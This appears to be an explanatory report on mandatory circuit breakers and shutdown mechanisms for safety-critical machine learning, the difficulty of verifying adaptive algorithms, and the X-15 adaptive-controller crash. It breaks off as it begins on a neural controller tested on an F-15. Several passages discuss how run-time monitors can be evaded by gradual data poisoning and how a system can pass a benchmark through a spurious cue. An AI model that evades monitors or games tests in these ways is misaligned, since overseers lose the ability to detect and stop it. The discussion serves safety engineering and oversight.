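# Mandatory circuit breakers for safety-critical machine learning, and why adaptive algorithms are hard to verify

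## What a circuit breaker for a learning system is, and why some want it required

A circuit breaker, in machine learning as in household wiring, is a mechanism that halts or limits a system automatically once a condition that someone set in advance comes true. Machine learning is software that takes its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers now put it into cars, aircraft, medical devices and trading systems, and where a failure could injure people or do other serious damage they call the system safety-critical. Some engineers, scholars and lawmakers want the law to require that any learning system able to cause serious harm carry a circuit breaker, or at least some means of stopping it. Part of their case rests on a difficulty with testing: a system that goes on learning after release may no longer be the system its makers tested. (The name "circuit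 breakers" also belongs to an unrelated training method for language models, which interrupts harmful internal representations while the model is generating text.)

### The four parts

Many American bathrooms have an outlet with a "test" and a "reset" button. This outlet, a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI), has every part that a circuit breaker needs. *What Is a GFCI?*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explains that it constantly compares the current flowing into a circuit with the current coming back. The part that makes this comparison is the run-time monitor, the component that watches a system in operation. If the two currents differ by as little as 0.006 amperes, some electricity is reaching the ground another way, possibly through a person. That difference is the trigger condition, the measured state or event that makes the breaker act. The GFCI then cuts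 the power within as little as 1/40 of a second, according to *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Whatever takes over after a halt is the fallback, which here is a dead outlet. The last part is a rule for restarting, which here requires somebody to press the reset button.

Even this simple device can miss a hazard. OSHA warns that it will not protect a person who holds the hot wire in one hand and the neutral wire in the other. All the current that goes out through that person also comes back, so the monitor detects no difference. Engineers would call this a missed trip, a hazard that causes no halt. A false trip is the opposite error, a halt when there was no hazard.

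The same four parts are harder to specify for a learning system. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that stops offering diagnoses when its confidence drops below 85% or its error rate passes 2%. Neither trigger is straightforward to apply, because the confidence figure comes from the model being checked, and nobody knows the error rate until someone has established the right diagnoses, which can take days.

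The fallback is harder too, because many machines cannot just be shut off. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common answer, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance but not fully trusted controller runs the machine, a safe controller stands ready, and a monitor determines when to switch between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, because there is no general threshold equivalent to 0.006 amperes.

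Designers also have to set the trigger early enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state x in which all the safety conditions hold, written φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for each condition i. The safe set contains only those states from which the system, under a given controller, will keep meeting the conditions for all later time. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time. A useful trigger has to fire at the edge of the safe set, and the location of that edge depends on what the fallback can do, so designers can't sensibly choose the trigger until they have chosen the fallback.

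Restarting gets the least attention of the four. One exception is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) deal with one another. It suggests graded responses, from higher transaction costs for a few very fast agents up to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a halt is a decision, so an organisation's governance body should own the trigger condition instead of leaving it in the code as a developer's constant. The system should also record the condition, the time and its own state at every halt.

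### Breakers that act alone and switches that people use

A shutdown capability, often called a kill switch, lets a person or an authority stop a system. Unlike a circuit breaker, which trips at a threshold people set beforehand, it works only when someone decides to use it. People can therefore use it against a hazard that no one anticipated when setting the threshold, but only as fast as they can notice the hazard, agree on it and act.

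Tomašev and colleagues call for both circuit breakers and "interruptibility", standard mechanisms by which authorised overseers can stop an agent safely. They add that automated oversight systems may need some of the same permissions because they react faster than people can. Giving an automated system permission to stop an agent would turn the shutdown mechanism into a circuit breaker.

Public debate tends to confuse automatic circuit breakers with shutdown powers held by officials. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House since July 2026, concerns the second. According to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Lieu, it would let regulators throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown. A law requiring automatic circuit breakers would be different, and evidence that one of these mechanisms works is not evidence that the other does.

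### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The need for a circuit breaker depends partly on whether the system changes after release. The US Food and Drug Administration distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get different readings in March and June.

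Defining a locked algorithm by its output works well for a device that classifies scans but less well for a chatbot, which picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently even when nothing in it has changed. It is clearer to call an algorithm locked if its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed in use.

Periodic retraining lies between the two. The FDA splits adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm works out a change from new data, and updating, in which the new version goes into use. A developer who retrains a model every few months can test the new version between these stages. The algorithm is locked between releases but may change a good deal over a couple of years. Fully adaptive products are rarer than discussion of them suggests, at least in medicine. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the American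 market were locked.

The distinction matters because engineers have to verify and validate a safety-critical system before they release it. Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. Hobbs and colleagues put these as two questions: "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. Suppose the requirements for a car state that its camera software shall find 99 of every 100 pedestrians in a set of test images. Engineers verify the software by showing that it does, and validate it by checking whether that is good enough on a wet road at night.

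Both exercises assess a particular version of the system, but an adaptive algorithm changes after that assessment. A breaker is attractive because its monitor and fallback are separate from the learning component, so engineers can verify them on their own. According to Hobbs and colleagues, that work gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the main controller changes. They also warn that such a mechanism is meant to add confidence, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller to begin with. Advocates of a mandate sometimes omit this warning.

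### Manheim's three kinds of limit

A more familiar remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews each decision before it takes effect. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) explains why this usually fails. Computers decide orders of magnitude faster than people, and that speed is a large part of why anyone uses machine learning. Slowing the system to a reviewer's pace loses this advantage, but a reviewer who lets it run at full speed is not really in control. Manheim still thinks some human judgement is necessary, because machine learning misses changes of context and attackers can craft inputs that fool it.

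Manheim's answer is to have people set limits on what the system may do instead of approving each act. Engineers often use the term "operating envelope" for the range of conditions and behaviour for which they have shown a system to be safe. Manheim describes three ways to define this envelope.

Where the dynamics are fully known, the limit can come with a proof. His example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars. The car may follow whatever driving policy its software has learned, as long as it stays far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if that vehicle brakes at a defined, physically feasible maximum rate. If all the cars obey the rules, they provably never collide, but the proof does not cover a car that breaks them.

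People can still set a fixed limit when nobody has such a model. Stock exchanges, for example, use halts that cap how far a price may move. Manheim reserves the name "circuit breaker" for this kind of fixed heuristic, though any of his limits could supply the trigger condition for a circuit breaker in the wider sense. A fixed heuristic has the advantage of requiring no understanding of the system, but Manheim admits that it gives "much less assurance that the system is safe" because the barrier has no connection to how the market works. He points to momentum ignition, a form of algorithmic trading abuse that persists in markets with these limits. This is a problem for a mandate, because the kind of limit that is probably easiest to write into a regulation also provides the least assurance.

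Manheim's proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, falls between the other two. Software monitors for signs that conditions have changed, and people adjust the limits at the slower pace they need. He imagines a system that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could feed it messages designed to make it ban accounts of the opponent's choosing. A statistical test for sudden change could detect the shift, and the system could then pause for review or leave the suspect data out of its training until someone had checked it. A regulator or an industry consortium could set the envelope, even if a private firm ran the system.

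Manheim knew of no such system in 2018, and he calls the idea "essentially a stop-gap measure". A circuit breaker also depends heavily on noticing the change. The Alan Turing Institute cautions that gradual degradation, or a patient attacker, can keep every metric within its normal range while the damage adds up. An opponent who corrupted the propaganda filter slowly enough might never trigger the test.

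### The argument for a legal duty

Governments have required breakers before. The National Electrical Code, which American states and localities can adopt as law, has called for GFCIs around underwater pool lighting since 1968, outdoor outlets since 1973, bathrooms since 1975 and kitchens since 1987, as CPSC records. The requirement spread place by place, and it mostly applied to new construction and major renovations. The argument for doing something similar with learning systems has four premises:

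1. Harm can outrun human reaction.
2. Testing before use cannot exclude that harm.
3. A halt is usually less harmful than letting the system continue.
4. Firms bear the cost of false trips, while other people bear much of the harm.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which harm developed too fast for a human supervisor to prevent it. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw what was happening and radioed three times for him to recover, but it made no difference. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case shows that an automatic monitor can succeed where a person is too slow, although the controller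 that failed was a person, not a learning algorithm. Financial markets and the AI agent incidents of 2026 are tests of whether software can also cause harm too fast for human supervision.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems may need in established safety engineering. The units differ (errors per image versus, in aviation, failures per flight hour), but that does not explain away a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude. Models are also unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and existing methods do not reliably recognise such inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong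 benchmark performance does not establish that the whole system will fail safely under distribution shift, when the data it encounters differ from the training data.

Testing cannot rule out all harm from a learning system, but it has never done so for bridges or drugs either, and the National Academies define safety as risk below a level that society tolerates. To justify requiring a breaker, an advocate therefore needs to show that testing cannot bring a particular system's risk below that level and that a breaker would. Adaptive flight control on the X-15 and F-15 aircraft and algorithms in hospitals provide cases for checking this.

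The premise that halting does less harm varies more between fields than the other three. It seems obvious for a bathroom outlet, but it was false for the F-16, where cutting the controls would have killed the pilot and a manoeuvre saved him. The Alan Turing Institute warns that false alarms can do more harm than the faults they guard against, especially when time is short. Where the premise fails, a law that requires a halt could make things worse, and it would have to require a suitable fallback instead. The premise is hardest to defend for automated vehicles. Industrial plant, with its long experience of automatic trips, offers a useful comparison.

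Even if all of this holds, it shows only that a prudent firm would install a breaker. The case for compulsion is that the harm may fall on outsiders. The operator loses business when a breaker trips needlessly, but the person injured when it fails to trip may be a patient or a pedestrian who never dealt with the firm. Competition can also discourage caution. Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent may lose out to a careless one. They do not conclude that a mandate is the only remedy, and suggest safety certificates that command a higher price and charges on agents that harm others. The National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025) advises businesses to write a right of intervention into their agreements when they buy AI systems. But a contract protects the parties who sign it, and the case for compulsion concerns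 harm to everyone else. That case is weakest in trading, where a firm whose program malfunctions may lose its own money first. The bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) rely on it most, since the harms their sponsors fear would fall mostly on outsiders.

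## Why a system that keeps learning is hard to test and verify

A neural network is hard to verify even when it is locked. Engineers check each component of ordinary software against a written specification, but the National Academies point out that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. Engineers train a network to detect pedestrians because nobody has managed to write down which arrangements of pixels show one, so they also have no definition to check the network against.

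Engineers can't test every image either. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. Each can take 256 values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but nobody can list the ones that aren't. Testers therefore have to assume that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs, and this assumption holds poorly for some learning algorithms. The National Academies give the example of a classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a flaw that tests would miss if most of their bears were also pictured in snow.

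Distribution shift makes testing even harder. The training data may omit some conditions of use or come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Statistical learning achieves a low average error partly by doing worse on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common, for instance when a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Developers can add a novelty detector to catch unfamiliar inputs, but networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires, so the detector may miss a new kind of object that differs in some other feature. According to the National Academies, engineers can't check the assumptions behind such detectors before deployment.

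### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex proofs

Verification had an early success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses few inputs, each with a physical meaning. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. The network scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

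Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but there could still be wrong answers for inputs between those tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties for every input in a region. Each network they studied has 300 hidden nodes in six layers. A node adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so it either passes the sum on or outputs zero. With every node fixed in one of these two states, the whole network is linear, and a standard method called simplex can determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. But 300 nodes with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

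The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most combinations of node states. It searches for an input that violates the property, and represents each node by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. The two values may not satisfy the ReLU function at first, and the algorithm repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. If it has to repair the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of that node. Every split narrows the possible values elsewhere, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes settled the rest. A consistent set of values gives a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds throughout the region.

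The tests of Reluplex covered ten properties. It proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, taking a total of about 110 hours, and ran out of time on four more. It also ran out of time on a property about strong turns.

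The search refuted two properties. One stated that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues attributed this to the networks' bias toward repeating their previous advisory and accepted the behaviour. The written property was wrong, which is the sort of mistake that validation has to find. The other, property 8, required the network to repeat a previous advisory of "weak left" or answer "clear of conflict" when the aircraft had plenty of vertical separation. After about 11 hours, the search found an input for which the network gave a different advisory, contradicting the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

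Better programming can speed up these searches, but there is a theoretical obstacle too. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. For problems of this type, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Checking is easy here because it only takes running the input through the network. To show that finding one is hard, they turned an arbitrary 3-SAT puzzle into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU node can evaluate a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

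y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value of y is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true. Extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly settle every question about every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify, as most of the ACAS Xu networks were.

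A correct proof may still not apply to the running code, because the proof assumes exact real numbers and computers round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and if two advisories have almost equal scores, an error of that size can reverse their order. Reluplex also rounded, because it used floating-point arithmetic to save time. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error passed one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence but doesn't guarantee a sound answer.

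### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Verifying ACAS Xu has since become routine. Developers of verification tools hold a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) listed 13 tools and 30 sets. In 2026, three of the tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some had never finished.

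The winning tool answered 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. That percentage depends on the choice of questions, and the tools' makers vote on which sets to include. One of the harder sets uses image classifiers trained specifically to be robust. One of these networks correctly labels 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, but the verifier could certify only 66% when every pixel value may shift by 2/255. The best tool answered 38 of the 60 questions in this set.

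The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, and in some of the 18 questions about it, only one pixel can vary. The two vision transformers, which share their basic design with modern language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. In 2025 the National Academies judged that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. They also thought it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The 2026 results give little reason to revise either judgement.

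Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers. Rounding is also an unresolved problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which the network doesn't use when it runs, so whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid can depend on the details of the computation. The organisers fixed a particular software version to make the scoring reproducible, but this doesn't establish what would happen on an aircraft's own processor.

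For cameras, the choice of what to verify is probably a bigger limitation than speed. Most of the image problems test whether small changes to pixels can alter the label. Proving that they can't is useful against someone tampering with the picture, but it doesn't cover fog or an unfamiliar kind of truck, which change the pixels much more. One set of problems is meant to cover more realistic changes. It uses a second network, trained to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the classifier is checked on everything that network can generate. The value of such a proof depends on how well the generator represents real variation, so engineers would have to validate the generator too.

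### How many hours a test needs

Where proof is out of reach, engineers have to rely on testing. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)ᵗ, or roughly e^(−pt) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate p would survive it at most 5% of the time:

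e^(−pt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours of testing, or about four months. The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for a single unit or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p hours, where p is the target failure rate per hour.

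Simulators can run faster than real time, but their results are evidence of how the system behaves in the simulated world. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and requiring lower error rates where the possible harm is worse. A separate team would collect the test data for each scenario. Testers can then stage a rare and dangerous event instead of waiting for it. They still need about 3/p trials for each scenario, and any situation outside the chosen scenarios goes untested.

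Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, go further and argue that no benchmark, however large, can establish that a deep learning system is safe. They contrast benchmarks with car crash tests. American regulators crash cars at 35 miles per hour and infer that the same car will protect its passengers at lower speeds, because Newton's second law, F = m × a, implies a smaller force. This causal theory lets regulators apply the result to crashes they haven't tested. They argue that deep learning has no such theory, because training lets a network use any correlation that helps.

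They illustrate this with an imaginary talking toy for children. A regulator writes a benchmark of dangerous and harmless requests, and every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing requests with that word, but still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using it. Stanovsky and colleagues add a real case in which a home assistant suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a live plug with a penny.

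The conclusion is too strong for a locked system. The 3/p calculation needs no causal theory and works even for an opaque device, provided that the test cases are a fair sample of real use. A regulator who drew thousands of fresh requests at random from real children's conversations would learn something about the toy's failure rate. Stanovsky and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, so the score reflects quirks of the benchmark. That is a good reason to use each test set only once, but it doesn't make sampling worthless. Their argument is much stronger when applied to conditions outside the sample, or to failures too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size.

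They propose requiring human oversight wherever a malfunction would be serious and putting warning labels on everything else, though they recognise that overseers may become a "rubber stamp". Manheim's objection about speed also applies to the proposal.

### What learning in use adds

All of the evidence so far concerns a fixed network. If a company runs 1,000 units around the clock and updates their shared software every week, each version accumulates 168,000 hours of operation. If no unit fails in that time, the 3/p rule supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.8 in 100,000 per hour, a bound nearly 18,000 times higher than one in a billion. The company also gets this result only at the end of the week, when it replaces that version.

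If evidence carried over from one version to the next, a year's worth of failure-free hours would support a failure rate of about 3.4 in ten million. But someone has to justify carrying the evidence over, and a new version may be worse than the old one for several reasons.

The simplest problem is that a proof about a network holds only for the weights it had when it was verified, because the verifier writes those weights into the equations it solves. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain the network that failed property 8, no proof about the old network carries over to the new one.

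New learning can also erase old skills, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a program might predict a car's stopping distance as a single weight times the square of the speed. If it learns the right weight on dry roads and adjusts it during a snowy winter, its predictions will be wrong when the roads dry in spring. A large network can handle both conditions, but ordinary training on winter data does nothing to preserve what it learned on dry roads, because it uses the same weights for both. Developers can mix old examples into the new data and repeat old tests, but only for skills they kept examples of.

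A system in use also affects the data it later learns from. For the verification competition, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. Suppose one of them kept learning from maintenance records. Mechanics would replace the parts it flagged before they could fail in flight, so the records would contain warning signs with no failures after them. The network could learn to treat those signs as harmless and gradually stop flagging parts that showed them. Testing the network on last year's data would not reveal this, because the change comes from the network's own operation.

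Continued learning also gives attackers an opening. They can already fool a locked network with a crafted input, and the National Academies report that on a standard benchmark researchers have not raised accuracy under such attacks much above 70%. But these attacks leave the network itself unchanged. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a system learns from, and the damage persists in its weights. A locked system can be poisoned only until training ends, and testing comes after that. An attacker can poison an adaptive system, like the propaganda filter Manheim imagined, after it has been tested.

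If each unit learns separately, a company with a thousand robots, each in its own warehouse, has a thousand different controllers to assess instead of one. Each controller produces 168 hours of evidence a week, enough to support a failure rate of only about 1.8 per 100 hours. Accident investigators would need the exact weights the unit was using when it failed. Sharing one set of weights across the fleet keeps the controllers identical, but it also spreads a bad update to every unit at once.

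Freezing a system does not necessarily make it safe. The National Academies argue that many safety-critical systems work in an "open world", where new vehicles and new diseases keep appearing, and that developers have to detect these novelties, collect data on them and retrain. A locked detector that was never trained on electric scooters cannot learn to recognise them, and a locked hospital model can become outdated as patients and practices change. The National Academies found little literature, and few standards or established practices, on evaluating learned components once they are in operation. They also warn that small changes to the data or parameters can have very large effects on behaviour.

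### Keeping the evidence up to date

For a small network with a written specification, engineers can repeat the proof after each update. Running the whole ACAS Xu set at the competition's time limits takes six hours at most, so a weekly update would leave time to check every property and withhold a version that failed one. Incremental re-verification could make this faster. Such a proof divides the problem into a tree of cases, and after a small change to the weights, a verifier can recheck the same cases and split further only where the old reasoning no longer holds. After a large update, the verifier may be able to reuse little of the tree. The method also requires an initial proof, so it can't help with a pedestrian detector that nobody could verify originally, and it is too slow for a controller that adjusts itself many times a second.

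Another approach is to limit how much each update can change the system. At least one tool in the 2026 competition, NNV, can analyse networks whose weights vary within a range. If a property holds for every setting in the range, the system can learn within it without a new proof. Properties are harder to prove over wider ranges, so in practice the system may be allowed to learn only a little. The limit must also be measured from the version that engineers verified. If it is measured only from last week's version, small weekly changes can add up to a large one over a year.

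Developers can limit changes in behaviour instead. If an update alters the answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the new version's chance of a wrong answer exceeds the old one's by at most ε, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. Measuring ε is fairly easy, since engineers can run both versions on recorded inputs and count disagreements without knowing the right answers. The rule of 3/p applies here too, so a million independent inputs without a disagreement support an ε of about three in a million. But developers update a system in order to change some of its answers, and where the two versions disagree, they still need to find out which is right.

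A regulator might instead assess the updating procedure, the rules for choosing data, retraining, testing and release. This seems sensible for periodic retraining, where people can inspect each step. But statistical evidence about the procedure accumulates slowly, because each update counts as one trial. A year of weekly updates with no bad ones supports only the claim that fewer than about 6% of updates are bad. Even that assumes next year's data will resemble this year's, which is doubtful in an open world and false if someone starts poisoning the data.

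Circuit breakers rely on the remaining option, which is to verify only the monitor and the fallback, as engineers have done in aircraft. But the monitor has to detect danger from something it can measure reliably, such as altitude or speed. A car's monitor may have to detect fog or unfamiliar objects by camera to determine whether the car is still within the conditions it was designed for. The National Academies caution that a detector that relies on machine learning for this will make errors of its own, so engineers would have to verify a learned perception system before they could trust the monitor.

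## Adaptive flight control: the X-15, the F-15 and run-time assurance

An aircraft's response to its controls changes in flight, so engineers were building self-adjusting flight controllers decades before they put a neural network in one. A movement of a tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air hardly turns it at the edge of space. The controller therefore has to vary its gain, which sets how far it moves a surface for a given difference between the rotation the pilot asked for and the rotation the aircraft achieved. If the gain is too low, the aircraft is sluggish, and if it is too high, the controller overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates.

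Designers can work out suitable gains beforehand for different airspeeds and altitudes, or they can have the controller adjust its own gain during flight. The US Air Force and NASA tested adaptive control on the X-15, a rocket plane that climbed as high as 354,200 feet. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, and the third had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

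The MH-96 raised the gain separately for pitch, roll and yaw until the loop driving the control surfaces was on the verge of instability, where it began to oscillate slightly at a known frequency. A filter picked out this oscillation, and a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference. The system lowered the gain if the oscillation was too large and raised it if it was too small. Thompson and Welsh write in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the aim was to have the highest usable gain at all times. The MH-96 adjusted only three gains and was far simpler than a neural network, but it was an adaptive algorithm in the sense used in this report, because its parameters changed in use.

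The method worked only as long as the size of the filtered oscillation reflected the gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and brisk stick movements all contain some of the same frequency, so they often made the system lower the gain too far. This seldom mattered, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain. Raising the gain too far was more dangerous. A large, slow command could push the electronics to their limit, where the signal could no longer carry a small ripple. The system then detected no oscillation and raised the gain past the critical value. The loop became unstable, and the control surfaces went into a self-sustaining oscillation, swinging as fast as their actuators could move them.

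NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the MH-96 met every requirement of its performance specification in the acceptance tests, and that only two lasting failures affected its performance in 65 flights. A pilot judged the aircraft "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain X-15s above the atmosphere and during re-entry. But NASA also describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and an unstable pitch loop had taken up all their movement.

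### The crash of November 1967

On the morning of 15 November 1967, Air Force Major Michael Adams launched from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet on his seventh X-15 flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight to the second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to arc, sending noise into the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The noise repeatedly drove down the MH-96's gains.

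Thompson and Welsh think this would have mattered little in the atmosphere. In near-vacuum, however, the X-15 steered with small rockets. High gain normally meant thin air, so the MH-96 armed the rockets when its average gain reached 90% of maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. Because noise held the gain down, the automatic rockets were off for most of the time Adams needed them, and no cockpit indicator showed this.

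He eventually began firing the rockets with a separate manual stick. He seems to have misread an attitude display that had two modes, and he turned the nose further and further from the direction of flight. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was travelling sideways, and it went into a spin.

Some ten seconds later, a failure-detection circuit cut off the signal from the gyro that measured yaw, which disabled the yaw damper. Again, no cockpit indicator showed this. To catch a broken gyro, the designers had set the circuit to trip whenever the reading exceeded 20 degrees per second. The gyro was working, but the aircraft really was turning that fast. This circuit breaker had a clear numerical trigger, yet it tripped on a fault that did not exist, in an emergency its designers had not foreseen.

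The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet in an inverted dive. Its gains were all at maximum because large commands and fast rotation had masked the oscillation that would normally have reduced them. The aircraft needed much less gain as the air thickened. The pitch loop became unstable, and the large signals still prevented any reduction in gain. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, and Adams lost effective control of both pitch and roll. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

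The accident board took two months to prepare its report. As NASA's *Michael J. Adams* summarises it, the board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift off heading because he was distracted, misread a display and possibly had vertigo, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. The board's two major recommendations were to install a heading indicator in the control room and to screen pilots medically for vertigo, and neither concerned the adaptive controller.

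Barshi and colleagues put much more weight on the organisation. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment, because they did not consider it critical to flight. Ground controllers saw erratic data and acknowledged the pilot's reports of malfunction lights, but kept assuring him that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it. They agree with the board that oscillations induced by the MH-96 produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft.

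*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. It is hard to judge how reassuring that is without knowing how many hours such vehicles have flown. The accident was also not purely a failure of adaptation. Thompson and Welsh list other design choices that could have prevented it, such as separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They add that the system worked as designed, but that the design had not allowed for this combination of events. In other words, the MH-96 had passed verification but had not been validated for an aircraft recovering from a spin with its controls saturated.

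Adams could have stopped the adaptation himself. Barshi and colleagues think the oscillations would probably not have occurred if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took the manual stick, as the procedure required. Later he could have turned the gain down by hand, but he was in violent motion and had no indication that the gain was the problem. The X-15 therefore had a shutdown capability but no circuit breaker for excessive gain. One was probably feasible, since a monitor could have detected the tail surfaces swinging continuously at their speed limit, which would have been visible despite the saturation. It could then have switched to the minimum gain, which NASA considered good enough for emergencies throughout the flight envelope. It is unclear whether this would have saved an aircraft already diving upside down.

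Thompson and Welsh also asked whether adaptation had been worthwhile. The fixed-gain X-15s handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, six times the speed of sound, and pilots gave the fixed-gain and adaptive systems similar ratings except where the air was very thin. They advised designers to check that an adaptive system had distinct advantages over a good simple one before accepting the added complexity.

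### A neural network that learned in flight

The case for adaptation is stronger when an aircraft has changed in a way nobody planned for, such as through damage. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested this in 2006 on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. An ordinary controller flew the aircraft by comparing its motion with a reference model of how it should respond, and small neural networks added corrections when the two differed.

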